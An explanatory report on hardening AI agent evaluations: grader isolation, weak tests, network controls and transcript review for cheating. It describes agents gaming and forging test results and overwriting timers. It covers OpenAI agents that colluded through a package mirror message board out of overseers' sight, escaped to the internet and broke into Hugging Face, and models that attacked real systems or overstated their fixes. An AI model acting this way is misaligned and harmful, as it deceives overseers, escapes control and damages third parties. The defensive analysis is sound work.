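SplitBench also makes an exception that can cause it to accept some false reports. Many DeepSWE tasks come with regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that the rest of the project still works. Converting each one by hand would have taken a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accept the original test runner's results for them. A candidate can forge these results and could therefore hide that it broke something else, but it still has to pass the tests of the new feature, which the judge checks by value.

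Houlamy and colleagues place several other threats out of scope, including flaws in the container software, leaks through hardware timing, and misuse of an outside service the agent is allowed to use. On Docker, a kernel exploit would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up.

### Separate containers that still report their own results

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also moved grading into a clean container. But as Houlamy and colleagues point out, the agent's code still runs in the container that computes the verdict. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues compensated by repeatedly attacking and repairing the tests.

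Their software first runs a task's reference solution and lists the files it changes, which are the files to copy into the grading container. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then reads the tests and tries to pass them without solving the task. If it succeeds, the same model repairs the tests or shortens the list of files, and the next attack targets the repaired version. This continues for up to 15 rounds.

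A careless repair could cause honest solutions to fail, so the software accepts a repair only if a review finds that it preserves the task, known good solutions still pass, and an agent that hasn't seen the tests can still solve the task. Claude Opus 5 solved the repaired tasks honestly in 91.2% of its attempts with these checks on, compared with 71.2% without them.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues then measured how often stronger models could cheat. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, as a share of attempts:

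| Type of attempt | Original tasks | After separation | After separation and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack by a model that can read the tests | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped most attacks that followed published exploits, since many of those exploits require the agent and the tests to share a container. It did almost nothing to stop an attacker that could read the tests. Repairs without separation did not work well either. When Zeng, Zhong and colleagues ran the same repair process but left the tests in the work environment, that attacker still succeeded in 92.8% of its attempts.

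One task, a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, shows why repairing the grader took so many rounds. At first the grader copied the agent's whole project into the grading container, so the agent's own tests could replace the real ones. After a repair fixed that, an attack disabled a comparison function that the tests borrowed from another library. The next version had its own comparison function, which the next attack overwrote. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. In the end, all three of Claude Opus 5's attacks on this task failed. Collecting many attacks first and then making a single repair was less effective, and all three attacks on that version succeeded.

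We can't compare the 63.1% directly with the 25% that passed SplitBench. Houlamy and colleagues used a newer attacker, different tasks and stricter limits on what it could try. The attackers also had different information. SplitBench's attacker saw the judge's code but not the hidden data, while a model that reads tests may be able to return the expected answers they often contain. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues do not say how many of the remaining successes came from forged results and how many from weak tests.

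Still, repairs help even when the test environment reports its own result, as the gap between 96.1% and 63.1% shows. An operator can apply them to tasks that SplitBench doesn't support. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the repair process to audit their tasks.

### Weak tests

Most of the attacks that got past SplitBench exploited tests that accept work which doesn't solve the task. They caused 47 of the 64 passes and affected 34 of the 180 tasks: 29 of the 68 from Terminal-Bench and 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE. Houlamy and colleagues describe what each test checked and how the attack satisfied it. A stricter test could have caught many of them:

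| Task | What the attack did | Why it passed | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the tokens in a dataset | Wrote every number below ten million | The test looks for the right number anywhere in the file | Accept only a file with a single number |
| Recreate an image with a rendering program | Produced an image of one pixel | The similarity score accepts it in place of the full image | Check the image's size first |
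| Repair a compiler's memory management | Turned off part of the cleaning, so some memory is never freed | The test checks that the compiler builds and passes basic tests | Measure whether the compiler frees memory |
| Save a geographic index in a portable form | Returned a reference to the index in memory | The test saves and reloads the index in the same process | Reload it in a new process |

SplitBench inherits these weaknesses because its conversions keep the original tests exactly. Houlamy and colleagues needed to keep them to show that their grader agrees with the original one. If they had also tightened the tests, they could not have told whether a different verdict came from the new design or the stricter tests.

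Careful review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. According to *every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, and the developers also had an agent try to cheat on every one. Yet when Zeng, Zhong and colleagues told three models to pass the tests without solving the tasks, the models found a way on 47 of the 89 tasks, even though they could not read the tests. Across 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, the models succeeded on 409, or 22%. Terminal-Bench has since released four newer versions, and the latest uses a hardened grader.

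Some tests in that larger audit checked only for signs that usually accompany a solution. One searched a configuration file for a certain setting, so an agent added the setting as a comment, which has no effect. Another required a program that reports the health of hard disks. An agent wrote one that ignored the diagnostic data and judged each disk by its file name, such as "healthy" or "failing". A judge outside the container would accept both solutions, because it would apply the same tests.

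Many tasks also have more than one weak point. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a fake display process, or replacing the program that lists the resolutions. Blocking one of these exploits can leave the others open, so it is safer to test the result the task is meant to produce. Here the grader could have taken screenshots at all three resolutions, since the display was meant to make that possible.

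### Running services

When the result of a task is a running server, copying files isn't enough to grade it. This is a documented limitation of Harbor's separate verifier, which receives only the listed files and no running processes. SplitBench has the same restriction.

If the operator can't restart the server in a fresh environment, the tests have to reach it in the original one. It is probably safest to run the judge outside that environment as an ordinary client that sends requests over a private connection and compares the replies with hidden answers. Interactive contest tasks use a similar setup, in which the checking code communicates with the program through a pipe.

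The operator has to supply the client that tests a server. In a Terminal-Bench task about a small database server, the tests used a client library from the agent's own files. One attack supplied a fake library that answered every call itself, without a server. A client outside the environment would have received no reply. But an outside client can only check the server's replies, not other requirements, such as whether its files have the right permissions or whether it will restart after a reboot.

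### Speed targets

A speed test needs a clock that the agent's code can't change. *KernelBench* is a set of tasks in which agents write fast routines for graphics processors. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) explains that KernelBench's grader measured elapsed time with an ordinary Python function in the same process as the submitted code. That code could replace the function with one that always returned zero, so even a slow routine appeared infinitely fast. The proposed fixes are to check that the timer is intact or to move it into a process that the agent can't modify.

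Moving the timer out of the process that runs the code helps a lot against an attacker that doesn't know how the test works. On 53 KernelBench tasks, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues put the timer and the rest of the grading in a separate process. Claude Opus 5's attack success rate without hints fell from 93.1% to 3.1%, and further repairs reduced it to zero. After all the repairs, an attacker that could read the tests still succeeded in 81.1% of its attempts, a higher rate than on Terminal-Bench.

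A judge outside the test environment could measure the time between sending a challenge and receiving the answer on its own clock. The candidate couldn't change this clock, but the measurement would include the time needed to start the program and send the data. For a routine that runs for a few milliseconds, those delays could be larger than the difference the task is meant to measure. Longer workloads would make the delays less important but would slow grading.

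### How a result was produced

For some tasks, the method matters as well as the result. A judge that compares outputs can't distinguish an agent that wrote a new feature from one that passed the work to a program that already had it. Candidates passed two of the five DeepSWE tasks with weak tests by handing code that used the new language feature to a complete compiler that was already in the image. Removing the compiler would prevent this, but an honest agent may need it to build its work.

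The same applies to an agent that copies a published solution, because the copied code works and will pass any fair test. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench are both public, and 12 of the passes under SplitBench relied only on public answers.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* therefore requires a transcript for every passing attempt on version 2.0. An attempt that exploited a loophole, such as by finding the solution on the internet, scores zero even if its tests passed.

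## Network access and shared services

Contest sandboxes give a submitted program no network connection. The program does not need one, because everything it needs is in the input. An agent's work, however, depends on other computers. Its model normally runs on a separate server, many tasks require software packages, and some require the web. The operator has to permit these uses without letting the agent reach anything else.

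### The connections an agent needs

Some harnesses, such as Inspect, control the sandbox from outside, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model. But many agents run inside the sandbox and have to call the model from there. For these agents, the operator can run a relay outside the sandbox that adds the API key to each request and forwards it to the model provider. The key then never enters the sandbox, which needs to connect only to the relay.

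The operator trusts the relay to forward only model requests. Allowing even those may be too permissive, because some providers' servers will search the web if a request includes that instruction. In August 2026, Prime Intellect found that the model server itself can open a route out of the sandbox.

Packages usually come from a mirror, a server inside the operator's network that keeps copies of public software. When an agent requests a package that the mirror doesn't have, the mirror downloads it and keeps a copy for later requests, so only the mirror needs an internet connection. The operator trusts the mirror to contact only the public package registries, download only packages, and give every run the genuine version.

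The operator can set up a proxy that makes web requests for the agent and refuses any site not on a list. A web cache also keeps copies of the pages it fetches. Some caches serve only stored pages, while others fetch the live page when they have no copy.

Programs also need a lookup service, DNS, to turn a site's name into a numerical address. Operators can easily overlook it because it doesn't deliver files or pages, but an ordinary lookup service forwards unfamiliar names to outside servers, so it is also a connection to the internet. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model got online through a badly configured lookup server during a training run on 20 September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) describes the fault as a gap in the filtering of lookups. An operator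 can reduce this risk with a lookup service that answers only for approved names and never forwards the rest.

Most of these services require a credential, such as a password or an access token, which determines what a run may do at the service. If all runs share one credential, the service can't keep one run away from another's files, and the operator can't tell from the service's log which run sent a request.

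### What a list of allowed sites can't control

A list of allowed destinations limits which servers an agent can contact, but not what it does there. Houlamy and colleagues mention agents that installed a newer version of the code they were supposed to repair, which already contained the fix. A package mirror would allow this even when working correctly. To prevent it, the operator has to restrict which versions the mirror offers for each task.

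Many sites also let their users publish material. Hugging Face hosts datasets that an agent may have good reason to read, but its users can also upload files and run small applications there. On 26 May 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's research runs had access to a web cache that could fetch live pages and passed on requests to create content as well as requests to read it. The agents found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed online, created a repository with them, and set up an application that relayed requests to other sites, which gave the agents a way to reach forbidden sites through a permitted one.

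A proxy can refuse requests that create or change content, but requests to read a page can still send data out, because the page's address can contain other text. Stored pages are safer because no request has to leave the operator's network. Houlamy and colleagues compared eight grading setups, including their own, and concluded that none fully prevents the misuse of permitted services.

### A message board on OpenAI's package mirror

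OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents used a permitted service to escape their isolation. Before July 2026, each training or evaluation run had its own isolated container. Runs that needed packages got them from an internal mirror that used JFrog Artifactory. Many runs shared a credential that let them write files to the mirror as well as download packages from it.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make the mirror fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the mirror. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on the mirror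 asking for it.

From 13 May, other agents found these notes and added their own, turning the mirror into a message board. They did not have to exploit a flaw, because OpenAI had given the containers write access to the same server, even though it had isolated them from each other.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the mirror, partly by using information from the message board. They exploited a common type of flaw that lets a user make a server send requests to an address the user chooses. Package mirrors are a natural target for such attacks because they routinely fetch files from the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

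### The June alert and the new mirror

On 26 June, agents in a run of ExploitGym, the benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, exploited another flaw and gained administrator rights on the mirror. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan for services on the research network, and responders traced it to the ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to get into the network, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

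The agents used the mirror so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found that the agents had created an administrator account and installed extensions to run commands. The responders took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

OpenAI brought a rebuilt mirror online on 6 July. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the functions with the known flaw and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

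These repairs dealt with the flaw that responders had found, but agents could still create folders on the new mirror. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The responders to the June alert had already identified the board, but their finding did not affect the decision to resume.

Shortly after midnight on 8 July (UTC), less than two days after the new mirror came online, agents reached the public internet again. That afternoon they started a second message board, storing messages in folder names instead of files. They later found more previously unknown flaws in the mirror and used it as their main route to the internet.

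### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. From 11 to 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take over parts of its production infrastructure. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after taking control of a single worker, they had administrative access across several clusters of machines.

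OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It detected the attack from a combination of security alerts, which it sorts with an AI model, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company closed the flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any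 day.

Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the technical timeline quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. In mid-July, they could tell that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not whose models it used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the mirror. This was eight days after agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face and 22 days after the June alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own clusters.

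The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that they had already been revoked in response to the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

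OpenAI also reported the newly discovered flaws in Artifactory to JFrog. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release fixing them lists eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

### What the agents wanted

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to ExploitGym's tasks. After studying about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents had attacked it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to Forlini, they found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had learned to produce the flag for any task, but still had no way to get the scorer to accept the flags as legitimately obtained.

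The second explanation fits the benchmark better, because ExploitGym doesn't give credit for a flag alone. It is also based on the agents' written reasoning at the time. OpenAI's technical report supports part of that explanation, describing several attempts to get the scorer to accept a flag as honestly earned.

Operators who use an AI judge should protect its instructions as well as the expected answers, because an agent that knows what the judge looks for can write a more convincing account of its work. SplitBench's judge is less exposed to this risk, and its code can be public.

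### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, so the agents had to exploit flaws to get around the block. In the four cases from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the tests had internet access by mistake, so the agents did not have to escape. The operators had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, and the models attacked real systems as if those systems were part of the exercise. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

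Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempts to hide the behaviour in these cases. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

An operator can catch this kind of mistake with a test before the run. A script in the work environment tries to reach several outside addresses, and the run starts only if every attempt fails. The script has to run with exactly the same settings as the agent, since even a small difference may change the container's network access.

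OpenAI's environment would have passed this test because it blocked direct connections. A test of the mirror might also have passed, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed on 6 July, a day and a half before agents got online again. Operators therefore need to test every service the agent can reach, and a failed attempt rules out only the route it used. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its network controls still work.

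Target names matter too, as the earlier case of a fictional target with a real company's domain shows. Internet standards reserve certain names for testing, including all those that end in ".test", and no public site can use them. If a fictional target has such a name, an agent that gets online by mistake won't find a real system at that address.

### Keeping runs apart

Starting every run in a new sandbox does little to separate runs if they share a service that keeps what they write. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the mirror's storage, including a stolen key. They used it to regain administrator access without finding a way in themselves.

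Removing a shared credential is not enough to stop agents from communicating. Agents on the rebuilt mirror still could, because they could create something that other agents could see, even if only a folder name. A safer design gives each run its own short-lived credential, limits that credential to downloads, and keeps anything the run writes in storage that the operator deletes afterwards. If a task requires several agents to cooperate, the operator can give them their own shared space.

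A mirror can also affect grading directly when it supplies the images an operator uses to build test environments. Starting on 9 July, an agent worked to replace a trusted image in the mirror's cache with its own, and eventually succeeded. The swap was meant to make the target machine for the agent's task start from the false image, which would have let the agent run commands there and complete the task. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the false image. Operators can guard against this by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each image where agents can't reach it and refusing any image that doesn't match.

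Operators should treat the package mirror as part of the sandbox's boundary. They should patch it as promptly and monitor it as closely as the software that isolates the agent, and keep its functions to a minimum. Artifactory had many functions that agents did not need for installing packages, and several of those functions contained flaws.

The package mirror does not always need an internet connection either. An operator can fill it in advance, disconnect it and give agents read-only access. Agents then can't install packages that nobody anticipated, which may rule out some honest solutions, but updating the mirror between runs reduces this problem. OpenAI took the stricter step of removing Artifactory from its research environment.

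### Tasks that nobody can solve

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

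Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason. Difficult tasks take longer, so these figures can't show whether agents turned to the board because a task seemed impossible or because they had more time to find it. In either case, leaving an agent to work on an unsolvable task for a long time is risky and produces little useful information.

Training had made the problem worse. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the timestamp. It received the full reward, which encouraged the model to try similar things again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model that led the attack.

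An operator can prevent some of these situations by running a health check like kCTF's before the agent starts. The check catches missing files and blocked downloads, but it needs a known solution, which many ExploitGym tasks lack. Dropping every unsolved task would remove the ones on which a stronger model could show its ability. The operator can instead limit the time for each attempt, let the agent report that it is stuck, and stop the run if the agent begins to probe the network.

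Instructions can also help. OpenAI compared the brief prompts it uses for research models with the instructions and harness of Codex, its coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, the Codex setup cut the rate at which models compromised outside infrastructure by more than 99%. But an evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do may leave out such safeguards, as OpenAI did in July, and the network boundary then has to be secure without them.

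### OpenAI's later network rules

On 20 July, OpenAI at first denied all outbound connections from its research runs and required every run to use a microVM. It then allowed some kinds of work to resume, one at a time. The August report sets out the longer-term rules:

- High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service. They can use only a cached internet service, and only where the work requires it.
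- Other research runs may fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves it for the particular case.
- Separate controls on the sandbox and on the surrounding cluster both restrict the network, so a mistake in one should not open the way out.
- Neither a run nor a service that an agent has taken over should be able to change these restrictions.

The September incident with the lookup server led to a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes an offline environment for training and evaluating its most advanced models. OpenAI saves and indexes real web pages so that models can practise searching and browsing without a live connection, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). All reinforcement learning for these models now uses the stored pages.

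In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without internet access and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

The environment still has outside connections, which OpenAI needs to collect measurements and logs and to check who is signing in. Constantin reports that the company says full isolation isn't yet possible because it needs some of these connections to run and monitor tests. An agent might misuse the service at the other end of any connection, so each service needs the same scrutiny as the package mirror.

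OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the research environments caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened the environments and extended its monitoring. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. After the September incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced training for another 11 days.

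Working offline also changes what an evaluation can measure. Stored pages become outdated, and they can't respond to an agent's actions, so an agent can practise with an interactive service only if the operator builds a working copy of it. A high score offline is weaker evidence of how well the agent would handle the live web. But every model sees the same pages, which makes scores easier to compare, and the operator can remove published solutions before the run. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off when it ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations on 9 October.

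## Records, reviews and the power to stop a run

An operator can discover long after a run that its score was wrong, because a test was faulty or the agent had copied the answer. Correcting the score requires records of the run. Records don't help much while an agent is attacking a system outside the sandbox, so the operator also needs a way to stop the run.

### What contests keep

Contest grading systems store each submission's source code, the time it arrived, the verdict on each test and how each run ended. If the organisers find a wrong expected answer or a faulty test, they correct it and rejudge the affected submissions. In DOMjudge, they can see which verdicts a rejudging would change before deciding whether to apply it.

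Before the results become final, an IOI team can also appeal a score it believes is wrong. If the appeal reveals an error in the tests, the organisers have to rejudge everyone's solutions, since the error may also have affected teams that did not appeal. Organisers compare the stored programs with each other to look for copying. Similarity checkers such as Stanford's MOSS can find shared passages even after someone has renamed the variables.

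These reviews are fairly easy because a submission is short and complete. The organisers can rerun it on corrected tests, and it normally behaves the same way. When a similarity checker flags two programs, a judge can read both in a few minutes and ask the contestants about them.

### Why agents are harder to rejudge

An operator can also regrade an agent's stored candidate if they kept the test environment's image and any random seed. But they can't exactly repeat the work that produced the candidate, because a model's output is partly random and web pages or packages may have changed since the first run.

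Regrading can correct a score when the tests were wrong, but not when information leaked to the agent during the run. For example, the patches that IQuest-Coder-V1 copied from the Git history would have passed again, so only a new evaluation in a clean environment could correct its score.

To find out which other results the leak had affected, people had to look at what the agents did. SWE-bench's public repository holds logs and transcripts for its leaderboard entries. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, outsiders used them to assess the leak's effect on the leaderboard.

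Few operators can read all their transcripts by hand, since a single leaderboard run can use billions of tokens. The agent writes much of the transcript, and its account may be wrong. In a sudo L7 task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. It began its report by saying that it had fixed the labelling, although known problems remained. Heiner and colleagues marked the attempt as a fail, even though the agent had repaired more than a rival that passed.

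Asking the agent whether it cheated is no more reliable. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the models in AISI's tests admitted cheating when asked.

### Searching transcripts for cheating

AI models can do much of the reading. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched transcripts that CAISI had collected for other purposes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method:

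1. Three AI reviewers receive the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. They also get a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count.
2. Each reviewer reports any suspected cheating with a reason, a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can find them.
3. The system averages the reviewers' scores. CAISI's published counts include detections with an average confidence of at least 5.
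4. People check each case of successful cheating.

While developing the tool, CAISI deliberately made the reviewers oversensitive, for example by having them flag every internet search. People could discard false alarms, but they would never see a case the reviewers missed. Disagreements between the reviewers helped show which rules were unclear.

Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent uses information that it would not have in the situation the test imitates. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. CAISI found successful examples of both:

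| Benchmark | How agents passed | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code that contained the fix | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests with code that would not work as a real fix | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Produced the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | Several, by five models |

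In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that sends a server into an endless loop, but it overloaded the server with random data instead. It passed because the grader checked only that the server had stopped responding.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Agents also edited SWE-bench's tests, but the edits had no effect because the harness restores the tests before grading. A low count of successful cheating may therefore reflect a well-protected grader more than a model that rarely tries to cheat.

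CAISI presents its figures as the cases that one version of its tool detected, and the tool may have missed others. The number of runs also varied between models. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can cheat far more often, as Jain found on SWE-Bench Pro. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that evaluators should repeat such reviews whenever the benchmark or the agents change, because more capable agents can use shortcuts that earlier ones could not.

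### Records the agent can't change

A reviewer can trust a record more if the agent had no way to alter it, which depends on where the operator collects and stores the record.

| Record | Who makes it | What it can show | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model and its replies | The relay outside the sandbox | What the model received and wrote | The model's explanations may be false |
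| Network log | The proxy or package mirror | Which services a run contacted | Runs that share a credential look alike |
| Stored candidate | The harness, after it stops the work environment | What the agent handed in | It doesn't show how the agent made it |
| Answers collected during grading | The judge's side of the connection | Whether the verdict was right, since anyone can recompute it | The candidate's code produced the answers |
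| Command history, test logs and other files in the sandbox | Programs the agent may control | Clues about what to investigate | The agent can edit or delete them |
| Final report | The agent | What the agent says it did | It needs checking against the other records |

The operator should copy the first four to storage that the agent can't reach. Otherwise, an agent that took over a service such as the package mirror could erase the evidence of how it did so.

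Operators can also look for traces of tampering. Heiner and colleagues need to do this because sudo L7's AI grader works in the same container as the agent. For every attempt, the harness records "tamper flags" for suspicious signs, including:

- a modified copy of the grading program
- altered system packages
- a file for the score that existed before grading began
- Git settings that change how edits are displayed
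- a starting version of the project dated after the container started.

In addition to using flags, the harness checks the grading program against a cryptographic fingerprint of the official release. It takes the grade from the program's output instead of a file the agent could change. When it identifies the agent's edits, it ignores the project's own Git settings, which could hide changes.

Tamper flags take little effort to add and give a reviewer something specific to check. But each one detects only a trick that somebody anticipated, and an agent with full control of the container could try to hide the evidence. Running the tests in a separate environment avoids much of this problem.

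### What BenchShield records

An agent can cheat without leaving a trace in its candidate. One Terminal-Bench 3 task was to work out which records in a telecom company's data belonged to the same customer. One agent wrote a program to do this, while another found the hidden answers in the benchmark's public repository and converted them to the required format. Both received full marks, and a judge given only the answers could not have told them apart.

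Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, present software that collects evidence during a run to distinguish such cases. They break the protection of a score into seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What has to be true | Does a separate verifier help? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see hidden data | Yes, in most cases |
| Authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the grader | Yes, in most cases |
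| Handoff | Only the declared files pass from the agent to the grader | Yes, in most cases |
| Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader | Yes, in most cases |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed output never count as passes | No |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers reveal nothing to later runs | Partly |
| Semantic adequacy | A passing result means what the benchmark intends | No |

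Zheng and colleagues studied 456 transcripts from three benchmarks to measure the effect of a separate verifier. Human reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of them (69%). The researchers selected the transcripts, and some of the agents had been prompted to cheat, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat. For each exploit, the researchers asked whether a given safeguard would have made it impossible.

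Running the tests in a separate environment would have closed the exploit route in 82–95% of the affected tasks on each of the first four dimensions. Blocking the network would have done so in only 2%, because most of these exploits happened inside the container. That figure would be much higher on a benchmark where agents mainly copy fixes from the web. None of the six safeguards helped with failure handling or semantic adequacy, which operators have to fix in the grading code and the tests.

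Zheng and colleagues then tested whether BenchShield could tell a run that used a flaw from one that merely had the opportunity. They used tasks where reading the files in advance could not settle the question:

| Type of run | No problem found | Flaw present but unused | Agent cheated | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent on a task with a flaw | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
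| Replay of a known exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield was correct in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict, or 84% of all cases if the 18 runs without a verdict count as errors. It never marked an exploit as clean. The test was somewhat artificial, because the exploits were replays and the honest agents had guidance to keep them honest.

An AI model that saw only the transcript, the task and the score was right 36% of the time. Always answering "no cheating" would have been right more often. The tasks were chosen because they needed other evidence, so the result shows how badly a reviewer can do when the decisive facts aren't in the transcript. It doesn't mean that transcript reviews generally fail. AI judges did well on ExploitGym, for example.

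BenchShield's recorder has no access to activity inside the container, so it infers which files and addresses an agent used from the text of the agent's commands. This method misses some direct network connections.

BenchShield also makes agent runs easier to rejudge, though not as easy as contest submissions. It seals the evidence from each run, so the operator can apply improved rules later without running the agent again. Applying the rules takes less than two minutes and needs no AI model. A full review, in which AI models also interpret the evidence, costs $5–10 per run.

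### Failing runs automatically or after a review

When a review finds cheating, the operator can let the software fail the run or have a person decide. CAISI recommends basing this choice on how common violations are. People can find and remove the affected runs afterwards if violations are rare, but if they are common, an AI judge can become part of the scoring and fail those runs automatically, as ExploitGym does.

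Automatic decisions are fast and apply the same rules to everyone, but they can penalize many honest runs when cheating is rare. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 runs on tasks with a flaw, and agents cheat in 20 of them. BenchShield wrongly flagged 3 of 50 honest agents on such tasks and caught 50 of 60 exploits. At those rates it would flag about 59 honest runs and 17 dishonest ones, so more than three quarters of the flagged runs would be honest. The rates come from small samples, but even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest runs than dishonest ones when cheating is rare.

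Human reviewers make mistakes too. In a study for sudo L7, two software engineers agreed on 85% of individual grading decisions, about as often as an engineer agreed with an AI grader. They were grading the quality of the work rather than looking for cheating, but their disagreements suggest that a single reviewer isn't enough for a disputed case. In the BenchShield study, three people independently reviewed each transcript.

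The response should also depend on the type of evidence. An honest agent has no reason to modify the grading program, so a confirmed change is a good reason to fail the run automatically. An altered system package may just mean that the agent installed something it needed, so a person should look at the transcript before changing the verdict.

Rules have to be clear before anyone can enforce them fairly. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told agents not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. The new rule allows agents to download the source code but forbids them to look up published analyses and exploits. Under another new rule, an attempt fails if the agent causes the required effect without using the specified vulnerability. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the AI reviewers.

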